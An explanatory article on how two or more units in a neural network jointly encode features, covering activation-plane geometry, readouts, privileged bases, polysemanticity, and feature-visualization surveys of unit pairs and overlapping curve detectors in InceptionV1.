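# Joint tuning of neurons: how two or more units together encode a feature

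## What it means for units to be tuned jointly

Joint tuning is the way the activations of two or more units in a neural network, taken together, vary with the network's input. The idea comes from neuroscience. A single cell in the visual system often fires for many different scenes, so an experimenter who records only that cell cannot tell which of them the animal is looking at. People who try to explain artificial networks face the same problem, because they often label one unit at a time based on the inputs that excite it. Many of these labels are correct, but researchers cannot use them to tell which of several inputs the network has received. They can often tell by also looking at the activation of another unit.

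### Units, features and tuning curves

A neural network turns an input, such as an image or text, into an output through a series of layers. Each layer contains many units, or neurons, and each unit outputs one number per input, called its activation. To compute an activation, the network multiplies every activation in the previous layer by a weight, adds up the products (usually with a constant), and passes the sum through a nonlinear function. A common choice is the rectifier, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero.

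*Neuron Interpretation* (Feucht and Bau, 2024) gives an example in which the previous layer's activations are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. A unit with weights 0.34, −0.02 and 1.01 receives the sum 0.068 − 0.008 + 0.606 = 0.666 and outputs 0.666. A unit with weights −3.33, −4.50 and −0.92 receives about −3.02 and outputs 0 because the sum is negative. It would also output 0 for a sum of −0.01, so we can't tell from an activation of zero how close the unit came to firing.

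Image networks apply the same weights at every position of the image, which produces a grid of numbers called a channel. Feucht and Bau point out that some researchers call the entire channel a neuron, while others use the word only for one position within it. The narrower use is consistent with the rule that a unit outputs one number.

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as a curve at a given angle, a dog's head, or the phrase "social security". Nobody has a fully satisfactory formal definition. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) consider three: any function of the input, any property that a human can understand, and any property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. They lean towards the last but admit it is slightly circular.

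A tuning curve plots a unit's activation against one property of the input. *Curve Detectors*, a study of units in the image classifier InceptionV1, plots activation against the orientation of a curve in the image and finds that each unit's activation peaks at a preferred orientation and falls away on either side. Because this plot covers only orientation, it would not show whether a unit also responds to colour.

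Tuning curves are a standard method in neuroscience, as *High-Low Frequency Detectors* notes, and neuroscientists have long debated how much one cell can represent. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues, 2023) traces the single-neuron doctrine, the hypothesis that individual sensory neurons encode individually meaningful features, to experiments in the 1950s that found cells selective for dots or for lines of one orientation. In *Single Units and Sensation* (1972), Barlow condensed his version of the doctrine into five dogmas. One holds that the sensory system is organized to represent the stimulus as completely as possible with the fewest active neurons, which may be more than one. Neuroscientists have since paid more attention to population codes, in which the pattern of activity across two or more cells carries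 the information.

### Two units at once

For two units, joint tuning is the map from an input x to the pair (a1(x), a2(x)), where a1 and a2 are the activations of units 1 and 2. Each input can be plotted as a point in the activation plane, with a1 on the horizontal axis and a2 on the vertical axis. After a rectifier, no activation is negative, so every point lies in the upper right quadrant or on its edges. Inputs that excite neither unit are at the origin, those that excite only unit 1 are on the horizontal axis, those that excite only unit 2 are on the vertical axis, and those that excite both are between the axes.

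A unit-by-unit explanation uses only the positions of these points along each axis separately. Two points on the same vertical line have the same position on the horizontal axis, however far apart they are. The invented activations below show what can go wrong.

| Pair | Input | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curve pair | curve at 20° | 6 | 0 |
| Curve pair | curve at 40° | 6 | 6 |
| Colour-and-shape pair | white plate | 7 | 0 |
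| Colour-and-shape pair | carrot | 0 | 7 |
| Colour-and-shape pair | basketball | 7 | 7 |
| Car pair | cat's face | 5 | 0 |
| Car pair | dog's snout | 0 | 5 |
| Car pair | front of a car | 5 | 5 |

In the curve pair, unit 1 prefers curves at 30° and unit 2 prefers curves at 50°. Curves at 20° and 40° are equally far from 30°, so unit 1 outputs 6 for both. The label "curves near 30°" is accurate, but unit 1's activation alone can't distinguish the two curves. Unit 2 can distinguish them because it responds to the curve at 40° but not the one at 20°.

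The colour-and-shape pair has a unit for round things and a unit for orange things. Both labels are correct but broad. Only the basketball excites both units, so together they pick out round orange things, a narrower category than either label. This combination could be a feature in its own right or just two features that happen to occur together. Olah (2023), in *Distributed Representations*, discusses a code of this kind, with separate neurons for "green" and "square", and counts the colours and shapes as the features. The network then represents a green square by composing them.

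In the car pair, unit 1 responds to cats' faces and to cars, and unit 2 responds to dogs' snouts and to cars. Each is a polysemantic neuron, one that responds to several unrelated features, and cars are the only feature they share. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes a real polysemantic neuron, 4e:55 in InceptionV1, which responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. To check whether it was responding to some subtle quality that cats and cars share, the researchers used feature visualization, which adjusts an image step by step until it excites the neuron strongly. The resulting images contained recognisable whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, with no element common to all of them.

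The car pair and the colour-and-shape pair have the same layout in the activation plane, with one input on each axis and one in the far corner, so a reader cannot tell them apart from a plot of the points alone. They differ in what the inputs along each axis have in common, and finding that out requires looking at the inputs.

### Three readouts

A readout is a calculation that recovers a feature from the activations of several units. A later layer of the network or a researcher may perform it. With two units, most readouts are one of three kinds, and each kind selects a region of a different shape.

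A weighted sum of two units' activations has the form r = w1·a1 + w2·a2. The two weights define an arrow in the activation plane, and r measures how far a point lies along that arrow. All points with the same r form a line perpendicular to the arrow, so the condition "r is greater than some threshold" selects everything on one side of a line. Interpretability researchers call a weighted combination of the units in a layer a direction. A single unit is the special case with one non-zero weight. In one of the codes that Olah discusses, the sum of neurons A and B represents green, though no single neuron does. *Feature Visualization* (2017) shows an example from a trained network, in which an image optimised for the sum of a "black and white" neuron and a "mosaic" neuron is a black and white mosaic.

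Weighted sums matter more than other readouts because a unit in the next layer computes a weighted sum of its inputs before applying its rectifier. The next layer can therefore read out a feature that lies along a direction in a single step.

The difference a1 − a2 is a weighted sum with one negative weight, so it is also a direction, and it selects the points on one side of a diagonal line. All points with the same ratio a2/a1 lie on a ray from the origin, and a range of ratios selects a wedge. If both activations double, perhaps because the contrast of the image rises, any weighted sum doubles but the ratio stays the same, so no direction can reproduce the ratio. A weighted sum can still test a single comparison, because "a2 is more than twice a1" means the same as "a2 − 2·a1 is above zero". Confining the ratio between two limits takes two such tests. Some features appear to need more than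 one direction. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) cites studies of toy models in which the representations of inputs form circles, so the position of an input is an angle that no single direction captures.

A conjunction requires both units to be active, with a1 above one threshold and a2 above another. It selects a rectangular corner of the plane, open towards the upper right. It also differs from a direction, because in a weighted sum a large value of one activation can make up for a small value of the other. The examples in the table hardly show this difference. The readout ReLU(a1 + a2 − 10) gives 4 for the basketball and 0 for the plate and the carrot, as a conjunction might. But a very round plate that drove unit 1 to 12 and left unit 2 at 0 would give 2, a false positive. Using the smaller of the two activations, which equals a1 − ReLU(a1 − a2),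 avoids this error. A network can compute that with an extra nonlinear step.

A successful readout does not prove that the network has the feature. Olah imagines a code with a separate neuron for every combination of shape and colour. Adding up the activations of all the red neurons would detect red perfectly, yet he argues that we should not credit such a code with a "red" feature. A linear readout can also fail when the neurons do carry the information. Four neurons that are each either on or off have sixteen joint states, enough to give every coloured shape in his example its own pattern, but a weighted sum cannot pick out most of the colours or shapes from those patterns. Recovering them requires a nonlinear readout.

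### Why the unit axes can be special

Units are worth studying, alone or in pairs, even if features are directions and a single unit is only one direction among infinitely many. This is because a rectifier is a nonlinearity that acts on each unit separately, so it treats the unit axes differently from every other direction.

A rectifier that receives the two sums 3 and −1 turns the point (3, −1) into (3, 0). If the plane is first rotated by a quarter turn, the point moves to (1, 3), the rectifier leaves it unchanged, and the reverse turn brings it back to (3, −1). The results differ, so rotating the axes has changed what the network computes. Without the rectifier, the two turns would cancel and the output would be unaffected. Elhage and colleagues call the unit axes of a layer with such a nonlinearity a privileged basis, and use the word "neuron" only for axes of this kind. A privileged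 basis makes features more likely to line up with units but does not guarantee that they will.

Klindt and colleagues describe how the incentive might work for a pair of units. Before the rectifier, points can lie in all four quarters of the plane. The rectifier leaves the upper right quarter unchanged and sends the lower left quarter to the origin. It flattens the lower right quarter onto the horizontal axis, where unit 1 alone has to represent every input, and the upper left quarter onto the vertical axis, where unit 2 alone has to represent them. They reasoned that units which are often active alone should be easier to interpret. In one layer of an image network, they found that the five images that most excited a unit tended to be less alike when the unit's activity was more correlated with that of the rest of the layer. This support is modest because it comes from a correlation in a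 single layer and relies on an automatic measure of likeness.

Some layers have no such nonlinearity. The transformer, the type of network behind current language models, has a residual stream, a list of numbers for each word or word fragment that every layer reads from and adds to. Layers do this almost entirely through matrix multiplication, so one could rotate the stream and adjust the matrices to compensate. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) did this to a trained model in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, after replacing the one component that depended slightly on the axes, and the model's performance barely changed. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026), a single-author preprint on small models, reports that independently trained transformers have residual streams that differ by what is effectively a random rotation, and that a single matrix aligns a given pair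 of models.

Theory therefore predicts that individual coordinates of the residual stream have no special meaning, but in practice this is not quite true. In a model with 200 million parameters, the 2023 rotation study found extreme values concentrated in some 20 to 60 of the 1,280 coordinates at a typical layer. If the axes were arbitrary, those values should have been spread out. The researchers ruled out several explanations and came to suspect Adam, the training algorithm, which rescales the adjustment to each weight separately. *Adam Optimizer Causes Privileged Basis in Transformer*, a follow-up on a model with 12 million parameters, states in its title that Adam is the cause. Whatever the cause, models trained with random rotations built in did just as well, so the network's performance does not depend on these axes. The joint tuning of two residual stream coordinates is thus largely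 a product of how the axes happen to lie, unlike that of two units behind a rectifier, which reflects the computation itself.

Knowing that the axes are special is not enough to determine how many units have a meaning of their own, and the evidence on that question is still changing. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that neurons are as sparse a basis for describing a language model's computation as the directions found by sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of a few learned directions.

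### Shared units and distributed features

The claim that a single feature uses several units often appears alongside the claim that a single unit serves several features. Hinton et al. (1986) made both claims in one sentence when they described distributed representations: a pattern of activity over many elements represents each entity, and each element helps to represent many entities.

A feature can use several units without any of them being polysemantic. Suppose two units respond to dogs and to nothing else. Explaining each unit separately describes both correctly and omits only that they encode the same feature.

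The reverse case is harder to construct. Suppose unit 1 outputs 5 for a cat and 5 for a car. If no other unit distinguishes the two, the layer has lost the difference, and what remains is one odd feature, "cat or car". To keep them apart, some other unit must respond differently. Let unit 2 output 5 for a car and 0 for a cat. Unit 2 alone now reveals the car, but detecting the cat takes both units, through the difference a1 − a2. So a polysemantic unit whose features remain distinguishable generally forces at least one of them to depend on a further unit. (The exception is a unit that responds to its features at reliably different strengths.)

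The same example shows that the direction in which a feature moves the activations isn't always the direction that detects it. A cat moves the point along the horizontal axis, to (5, 0), but that axis is a poor detector of cats because a car has an equally high value on it.

A layer can have polysemantic units even when it has enough units to give each feature its own. For example, two units can hold two features along the diagonals, with one feature raising both activations and the other raising a1 while lowering a2 (which requires activations that can go negative). Both units are then polysemantic, but there are only as many features as units, and a 45° rotation would give each feature its own unit. Superposition is a stronger condition, in which a layer represents more features than it has units, so no rotation can give every feature its own unit.

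## Mapping the responses of two units together

Every point in the activation plane comes from an input, so mapping how two units respond together starts with finding inputs. A researcher can run a dataset through the network and record both activations for every item, which shows which joint responses are common. A researcher can also make new inputs by adjusting an image step by step until the two units respond in a chosen way. This can produce joint responses that nothing in the dataset does.

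### Recording both activations over a dataset

For an image classifier, the dataset is usually ImageNet, the large collection of labelled photographs on which InceptionV1 was trained. Each photograph gives one point in the plane (or one point per position in the photograph), and many photographs give a cloud of points. In *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019) collected activations like this for whole layers of InceptionV1. They took one random position from each of a million images, and found that 100,000 images were often enough.

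The cloud shows how often both units are active and how strongly their activations correlate, and it includes weak and moderate responses as well as extreme ones. It doesn't show what in a photograph caused the response. *Human-aligned Deep Learning* (2025) gives the example of a network for which the images that activate it most all contain a cat and a basketball. The network may be responding to the cat, the ball or both.

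A further problem with two units is that the dataset may lack images that would strongly activate both. The cloud could then lie along the two axes and leave the far corner empty. For example, one unit might respond to broccoli and the other to elephants, while no photograph in the dataset shows an elephant made of broccoli. Hamblin, Alvarez and Konkle (2024) open *Optimizing For Possible Feature Combinations in Discriminative Vision Models* with such a picture, generated by DALL-E 3, and point out that people see the broccoli and the elephant at once. A classifier with separate units for the two might also respond to both.

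The corner may also be empty because the two units compute opposite things. Hamblin and colleagues imagine a "pointy" unit that outputs x and a "rounded" unit that outputs −x, where x is some quantity the network calculates from the image. Whenever one is positive the other is negative, so no image can excite both.

The two clouds look the same, and more photographs of the same kind won't separate them. If none of N randomly drawn images excites both units, we can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3 in N images from that source would. With a million images this limit is tight, but it only covers how often ordinary photographs excite both units. It applies equally to the broccoli and elephant units and to the pointy and rounded ones. Carter and colleagues acknowledge the same limitation in their atlases, which show only activations that occur in the sample and give little help in thinking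 about new combinations.

Two units that are always active together in the data may look like duplicates even if they respond to different features. For example, one may respond to cows and the other to the grass that cows stand on. To tell them apart, researchers have to find or make an image that excites only one of them.

### Making an input by gradient ascent

A unit's activation is a differentiable function of the pixels (almost everywhere), so the network's own arithmetic reveals which way to change each pixel to raise it. Feature visualization, also called activation maximization, starts from an image of random noise x. It computes the gradient of the activation a with respect to every pixel, adds a small multiple of that gradient to the image, and repeats:

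x ← x + γ · ∂a/∂x

Here γ is the step size. The network's weights stay fixed, and only the image changes. For two units, the researcher replaces a with some function of a1 and a2, and most of what follows is about how to choose that function.

Without restrictions on the image, this procedure gives poor pictures. *Feature Visualization* reports that they fill up with noise and high-frequency patterns to which the network responds strongly but which don't occur in real photographs. Researchers may therefore penalise fine detail, or shift, rotate and rescale the image slightly at each step so that only patterns that withstand these changes survive. A stronger restriction is to search only among images that a second network, trained on real data, can generate. Most of the images in *Feature Visualization* took 2,560 steps, with shifts of up to 16 pixels and rotations of up to 5 degrees.

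How strong the restriction should be depends on the purpose. A weak restriction allows images far from anything the network normally processes, while a strong one gives realistic images but can bring back the correlations in the data that synthesis was supposed to avoid. This matters a good deal for a pair of units, because a generator trained only on ordinary photographs may be unable to produce the broccoli elephant, and the search would then fail even though the classifier allows the combination.

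### Adding two units and moving between them

The simplest function of two activations is their sum, a1 + a2, which was the objective used to make the black and white mosaic mentioned earlier. The mosaic activates both units at once, so a reader can see how the patterns they respond to combine, which two separate pictures would not show.

A high sum doesn't guarantee that both units are active, since one very active unit can make up for an inactive one. Also, most images in *Feature Visualization* maximise a whole channel, that is, a unit's activations summed over all positions. So an image could score well on the sum of two channels by showing one pattern on the left and the other on the right, without exciting both units at any single position.

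Interpolation replaces the sum with a weighted mixture, (1 − t)·a1 + t·a2. The image maximises unit 1 alone at t = 0 and unit 2 alone at t = 1, and the values in between give a series of images. Google's announcement of *Feature Visualization* shows six images, running from a unit for artistic patterns to a unit for lizard eyes, in which swirls of colour gradually turn into eyes.

Such a series is hard to read if each picture starts from its own random noise. An eye may appear at the top left of one and the bottom right of the next, and these random differences in layout hide the change caused by t. *Feature Visualization* addresses this in two ways. It adds an alignment term, which rewards similar activations across the pictures in lower layers of the network. It also builds each picture as the sum of a part of its own and parts shared with the rest of the series. Every picture helps adjust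 the shared parts, so large shapes tend to settle in the same place, while the separate parts let each picture differ where its objective requires it.

The drawback of the alignment term is that each picture is no longer optimised solely to maximise its own mixture. The series illustrates how two units can blend but doesn't measure how strongly they can respond together.

There is also a geometrical reason why interpolation can miss joint responses. Suppose, with both activations scaled to a maximum of 1, that the best the network allows is (1, 0), (0, 1) or (0.4, 0.4). At t = 0.5 the mixture gives 0.5 for each of the first two points and 0.4 for the third. At any other t, one of the first two does better still. A perfect search would therefore jump from unit 1 alone to unit 2 alone and never produce the image that excites both, although that image exists. (Real searches often stop at a local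 maximum, so they may come up with blends anyway.)

### Asking for a particular ratio

Hamblin and colleagues avoid this by asking for a direction in the activation plane. Let y = (y1, y2) be the activations of the two units for an image. The target is the arrow of length 1 at angle θ:

h = (cos θ, sin θ)

At θ = 0°, the target is for unit 1 to be active and unit 2 to be at zero, and at 45° it is for both to be equally active. The activations are taken before the rectifier, so they can be negative and θ can cover the full circle. At 225°, for example, the target is for both units to be equally far below zero.

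A search can aim for the direction h by maximising the cosine similarity, (y·h)/(|y||h|), which is 1 when y points exactly along h, whatever the length of y. At 45°, an image that gives (0.1, 0.1) therefore scores 1, just as one that gives (0.5, 0.5) does, so the search could stop at an image that barely affects either unit. The dot product y·h gives higher scores to stronger activations, but it has the same weakness as the sum (at 45° it is the sum divided by √2).

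Hamblin and colleagues multiply the two measures together, with extra weight on the angle:

C = (y·h)^(p+1) / (|y||h|)^p

The score is the dot product times the pth power of the cosine similarity, with p = 4. Since |h| = 1, a point at distance r from the origin and at an angle δ from the target scores r·cos⁵δ. An angle of 10° lowers the score by about 7%, and 30° lowers it by about half.

The table compares three invented points for a target of θ = 45°, where h = (0.707, 0.707).

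| Activations y | Dot product | Cosine similarity | C with p = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.1, 0.1) | 0.14 | 1.00 | 0.14 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| (1.0, 0.1) | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.28 |

For the point (1.0, 0.1), the dot product is 0.707 × 1.1 = 0.78 and the length of y is √1.01, or about 1.005. The cosine similarity is therefore 0.77, and its fourth power is 0.36, so C is 0.78 × 0.36 = 0.28. Cosine similarity alone doesn't distinguish the weak point from the balanced one, and the dot product alone is highest for the lopsided point. C is by far the highest for the balanced point.

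The formula itself was not new. Carter and colleagues had used it in 2019 to draw pictures of the activations of whole layers, because they found it helpful to emphasise the angle. Hamblin and colleagues turned it into a way of surveying a pair. They worked on InceptionV1, in four steps:

1. They recorded activations over a sample of ImageNet and picked out the pairs in a layer with the highest correlation, the lowest, and the one closest to zero.
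2. They maximised each unit of a pair by itself and used the result to scale its axis, so that 1 means the most that unit reached when nothing constrained the other.
3. They maximised C for 60 evenly spaced angles, about 6° apart.
4. They repeated the third step from five different noise images, which makes 300 searches for each pair.

The scaling matters because units differ in range. If unit 1 could reach 100 and unit 2 only 10, a raw activation of 10 in both would be unit 2's maximum but only a tenth of unit 1's. Without scaling, 45° would therefore not be a fair test of whether the two can be strongly active together.

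They draw the results as a "feature combination plot". For each angle, a dot marks the activations of the best image from the five starts, and every second dot has its image beside it. A grey cloud behind the dots shows the responses to ImageNet photographs on the same scale. A red loop around the origin shows the average score over the five starts, and it lies further out where the score is higher. Because the loop plots scores rather than activations, its overall size is arbitrary and only its shape is meaningful. A dot far from the origin together with a dent in the loop would mean that one start succeeded where others failed.

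### Which combinations are possible

The two most anti-correlated units in conv2d2, an early layer, respond to gratings (patterns of parallel stripes) in opposite orientations. Photographs rarely excite both. Synthesis also had great difficulty exciting both, and the red loop collapses in the upper right quadrant, where both activations are positive. Synthesis did well in the other three quadrants, so a general failure of the method doesn't explain the collapse. An unlucky start is also an unlikely explanation, because about a quarter of the 300 searches aimed at the upper right quadrant.

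Unlike the grating pair, the pointy and rounded units from the thought experiment could not both be strongly negative either, since one is always the negative of the other. Their loop would therefore collapse in the lower left quadrant as well. The loop for the grating pair collapses only in the quadrant that the next rectifier leaves unchanged, where both units would pass a signal on. Hamblin and colleagues find this curious and suggest that the network has learned a constraint that prevents this combination because it would cause errors downstream. That would be a striking result, but they do not test it.

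Other pairs in the model are also anti-correlated over ImageNet, but their loops do not collapse. Their units seldom respond to the same photograph, yet we can make an image that excites both, as with the broccoli and elephant units. So we can't tell from a negative correlation alone whether a pair's loop will collapse.

Pairs of units with near-zero correlation can also differ in which activations they can reach together. Hamblin and colleagues show two pairs whose activations have no covariance over ImageNet. In the first, once the units are at their limits, it appears that one activation can rise only if the other falls in proportion. The dots trace a diamond, |y1| + |y2| = 1, and the best balanced image reaches about (0.5, 0.5). In the second, each unit can come close to its own maximum almost regardless of the other, so the dots approach a square and the best balanced image lies near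 (1, 1). If the diamond is the true limit, a later unit that needed both activations above 0.6 would never fire for the first pair, though it could for the second.

Hamblin and colleagues presented this work as a poster in August 2024. Their short conference paper covers a handful of pairs in one model, chosen for their correlations, which are mostly extreme. The plots show that pairs with similar correlations can differ in how readily their two units activate together. The paper doesn't report how many anti-correlated pairs are hard to activate together, so it can't be used to estimate how common such pairs are.

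Finding one image that excites both units proves that the network allows joint activation, but failing to find one is much weaker evidence that it doesn't, because gradient ascent can get stuck and the restrictions on the image may exclude one that would have worked. For the grating pair, we can say only that joint activation is very hard to find, although the contrast with the other quadrants makes it reasonable to guess that it is impossible.

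### Whether synthesised images mislead

Even when a search finds an image that excites two units, the image may do so through a pathway that the network rarely uses for photographs. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) make this objection to feature visualization in general, with three lines of argument.

Geirhos and colleagues began by deliberately altering networks. In one case, they changed InceptionV1 so that the synthesised images for a whole layer became arbitrary pictures, while its accuracy on photographs fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. Few researchers will encounter a network that someone has tampered with, and they offer this only as proof that synthesised images can change while a network's ordinary behaviour stays almost the same.

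Their second, more worrying argument is about normal networks. They used units in the last layer of InceptionV1, each of which is known to detect one class. If a synthesised cat image works by showing the network cat features, it should activate roughly the same units in earlier layers as a photograph of a cat does. They measured the similarity of activations in each layer on a scale where 1 is the similarity between photographs of the same class and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes. The synthesised images scored around 0 through the first two thirds of the network, which means that a synthesised cat was about as similar to a photographed cat as a photographed aeroplane or pizza was. The score rose only in the last third.

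They concede that some mismatch in the earliest layers is harmless, since a synthetic picture can have odd textures and still show a cat. The low scores in the middle layers are harder to excuse, because other researchers describe units there as detectors for parts of objects. However, the test used only one network, one way of making the images, and last-layer units. It doesn't directly measure what happens for a pair in conv2d2, which has few earlier layers where the routes could diverge.

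The third argument is mathematical. Suppose we know which images give a unit its highest activation, 10, and its lowest, 0. If we guess 5 for every new image, we are never wrong by more than 5. Geirhos and colleagues prove that, for neural networks in general, no other rule can guarantee a smaller error, because there is always another network with the same two extremes and different behaviour in between. No rule can even guarantee a correct prediction of whether the new activation will be closer to 10 or to 0. Such guarantees are possible only under drastic assumptions, for example that the function is constant or is a straight line in a single input variable. This is a worst-case result, so synthesised images may still be informative about the networks people actually train, but this has to be tested by experiment.

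A combination plot is a set of 60 such extremes. It traces the edge of the two units' possible joint responses but shows little of the interior. We need only the edge to know which combinations are possible, and an image that reaches it in a strange way still counts. The critique applies much more strongly to interpretations of the pictures. The black and white mosaic shows that the two preferences can coexist in one image, but we can't conclude that the pair encodes black and white mosaics whenever both units respond to a photograph.

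Geirhos and colleagues recommend using synthesised images to explore rather than to confirm, and always combining them with samples from a dataset. The grey cloud in the combination plots provides these samples for a pair of units. If a synthesised point lies far outside the cloud, the network is working well beyond its ordinary range. This is probably common, since Geirhos and colleagues also observe that synthesised images usually produce much larger activations than photographs do.

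Photographs can also correct a wrong label. *Feature Visualization* describes a unit in layer mixed4a whose synthesised image resembles the top of a dog's head, with eyes. When the researchers generated several deliberately varied images for the unit, some had no eyes, so they broadened the description to fur texture. The photographs that excited the unit were consistent with this, including one of a spoon with the colour and texture of fur.

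Recorded data doesn't cover combinations that are missing from the dataset, which was the original reason to synthesise images. Geirhos and colleagues add that someone can also rig a network to give misleading dataset samples, so even using both methods together does not guarantee protection against tampering.

Pasting parts of real photographs together can test new combinations. The resulting images are unnatural, but they stay closer to ordinary inputs. Carter and colleagues noticed that one activation pattern in InceptionV1 seemed to represent both the red stitching on a baseball and a shark's white teeth and pink mouth. When they pasted a small baseball onto a photograph of a grey whale, the network's top answer changed to great white shark. With a larger ball, it changed to baseball. Across ten such patches, each tried on 1,000 photographs, the network's answer changed to the intended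 class for about 2 in 5 photographs. These tests measured the final classification rather than the activations of two units, but one could record those just as easily.

### Synthesis for several units since 2025

Recent work has mostly applied the older objectives to larger sets of units. *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025) first identifies the neurons that contribute to a classifier's prediction and then makes one image that maximises the sum of their activations. To keep the image realistic, it fixes the strength of each spatial frequency and optimises only the phase. As described above, a few strongly active neurons can make the sum large even when the others respond weakly.

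*Probing the Probes* (2025) makes images for directions that weight many channels of another classifier, ResNet50, and reports that maximising cosine similarity alone often produces high-frequency artefacts. The images for a direction trained to detect cars contained vegetation and stretches of road, which suggests that this readout relied partly on the surroundings of cars. The researchers then trained a second direction on images that the first had wrongly classified as cars, and subtracted the part that the two had in common. The road and vegetation became far less prominent.

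Neuroscientists have gone further in searching for images that evoke two responses at once, though in brain regions rather than single cells. They train an encoding model, which predicts the activity of each voxel (a small block of brain tissue) from the image a person is viewing, and then search for images that raise the prediction. *Visualizing and Controlling Cortical Responses Using Voxel-Weighted Activation Maximization* (2025) does this with a model that predicts brain responses from units in many layers of a network, so each target is in effect a weighted set of units. The images reliably raised activity in the targeted regions when people viewed them in the scanner. This partly answers Geirhos and colleagues, because the experimenters tested the images on the system they wanted to understand, though they measured the strength of the response and not the route that produced it.

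In *NeuroVolve*, Chen, Jamison and colleagues (2025) added the predicted responses of two regions or subtracted one from the other. When they raised the predicted responses of both the fusiform face area, which prefers faces, and the parahippocampal place area, which prefers scenes, the images combined faces with buildings or other surroundings. When they raised the face area's response and lowered the place area's, the faces remained and the background went blank. The second result is informative because ordinary photographs seldom show a face without any setting, so a recorded dataset would have few points where the face area's response is high and the place area's is low.

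The evidence for these two-region images comes from a second encoding model that was not used in the search. It also predicted that each region's response would move in the intended direction, but both models were trained on the same kind of brain recordings, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a search can exploit a model's errors on unusual images. They ran a scanner experiment with six new participants, but only for images targeting a single region, the amygdala. Images designed to raise its activity did so, but no more than the best natural photographs, and the drop for images designed to lower it was not statistically significant. Chen and colleagues propose targeting specific activation levels in future, which would make the method more like the survey of angles by Hamblin and colleagues.

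Gradient ascent doesn't apply directly to the text input of a language model, because a token (a word or word fragment) can only be swapped for another, not changed by a tiny amount like a pixel. *ADAPT* (2026) searches for prompts that excite one learned direction of a sparse autoencoder at a time. Each direction combines many units, so a successful prompt raises their joint response, but the objective rewards only a high total, regardless of how the units divide it.

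## Neighbouring units with overlapping tuning curves

In the curve pair described earlier, unit 1 responded equally to curves at 20° and 40°, and unit 2 could distinguish them. If two units have smooth, overlapping tuning curves, their activations together can give the angle of the curve, not just a choice between two candidates. Neither activation gives the angle alone.

Neuroscientists know the problem from V1, the first area of the visual cortex. Macmillan's *Orientation Tuning of Simple Cells in V1, and Population Coding*, an interactive exercise for students, shows that a V1 cell's response depends on both the orientation and the contrast of the stimulus. A moderate response could therefore come from a faint pattern at the cell's preferred orientation or from a high-contrast pattern at another angle.

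### Reading an angle from two activations

Suppose that unit A prefers curves at 0° and unit B prefers curves at 40°. Both have a bell-shaped (Gaussian) tuning curve with a width of σ = 20°. For a curve at angle θ, their activations are

a = c · exp(−θ² / 2σ²)

b = c · exp(−(θ − 40)² / 2σ²)

where c is the strength of the stimulus, which we don't know. If c is 1 and A outputs 0.61, the curve could be at −20° or at +20°. If c can take other values, many more angles fit. All four stimuli in this table make A output 0.61.

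| Strength c | Angle θ | a | b | a/b | 20 − 10·ln(a/b) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −20° | 0.61 | 0.01 | 54.6 | −20° |
| 1 | 20° | 0.61 | 0.61 | 1.00 | 20° |
| 0.61 | 0° | 0.61 | 0.08 | 7.39 | 0° |
| 2 | 30.9° | 0.61 | 1.80 | 0.34 | 30.9° |

The last column recovers the correct angle each time. To see why, divide a by b, which removes c, and take the logarithm. With 2σ² = 800, this gives

ln(a/b) = [(θ − 40)² − θ²] / 800 = (1600 − 80θ) / 800 = 2 − θ/10

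and therefore θ = 20 − 10·ln(a/b), in degrees. Once we know θ, we can also recover the strength, since c = a·exp(θ²/800). Two activations are enough to solve for two unknowns.

Each angle therefore has its own ray in the activation plane, so a later layer can test for a range of angles with two weighted sums, without computing a logarithm. For example, the angle lies between 10° and 30° when ln(a/b) is between −1 and 1, which is true when 2.72a − b and 2.72b − a are both positive.

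The second unit also helps where A's response is least informative. A's tuning curve is almost flat near its peak, so rotating a curve from 0° to 5° lowers a by only 3%. The same rotation raises b by 60%, from 0.14 to 0.22, because these angles fall on the slope of B's tuning curve. So the unit whose label best describes a curve may be the least sensitive to small rotations of it.

For any two preferred angles μA and μB, the formula becomes

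θ = (μA + μB)/2 − [σ²/(μB − μA)]·ln(a/b)

The factor in square brackets is 10 in the example. If the two units were 10° apart, it would be 40, and the same error in the ratio would produce four times the error in degrees. Spacing the units very far apart is also a problem, because few curves excite both.

### Where the ratio fails

A trained classifier normally gives the same activations each time it receives the same image, so "noise" here means everything else in the image that affects the two units, such as texture or clutter. This noise has little effect on the estimate when both units respond well. At 20°, an error of 0.05 in a shifts the estimate by about 0.8°. At −20°, where b should be 0.01, the same error in b shifts the estimate by 17°. An error of −0.05 would make b negative, so the logarithm of the ratio would be undefined.

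Rectified units make this worse because they output exactly zero beyond some angle, whereas a Gaussian never reaches zero. When b is zero, we learn only that the curve lies outside B's range. If A's output were also zero, we wouldn't know that there was a curve.

Two curves at once cause a different kind of error. Suppose the image contains one curve at 0° and another at 40°, both of strength 1, and their effects on each unit add up. Each unit then outputs 1 + 0.14 = 1.14. The ratio is 1, so the formula gives 20°, where there is no curve. More precise activations wouldn't help, because a single curve at 20° with strength 1.87 would produce exactly the same two outputs. A third unit that prefers 20° would distinguish the two cases, since it would output 1.87 for the single curve but 1.21 for the two curves.

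The formula also assumes that both tuning curves have the same, known width. If the width is really 25°, a stimulus at 30° gives an estimate of 26.4°. The estimate is correct only at the midpoint, 20°, where the two activations are equal whatever the width.

### The ten curve detectors in layer 3b

In 2020, Cammarata and colleagues studied a family of units like this, the ten curve detectors in layer 3b (mixed3b in full) of InceptionV1, each with a different preferred orientation. They took photographs that excited a curve detector, rotated them, and recorded how all ten units responded at each angle. Plotted on the same axes, these responses form a joint tuning curve. Each unit's curve is a roughly Gaussian bump, and as one unit stops firing another starts.

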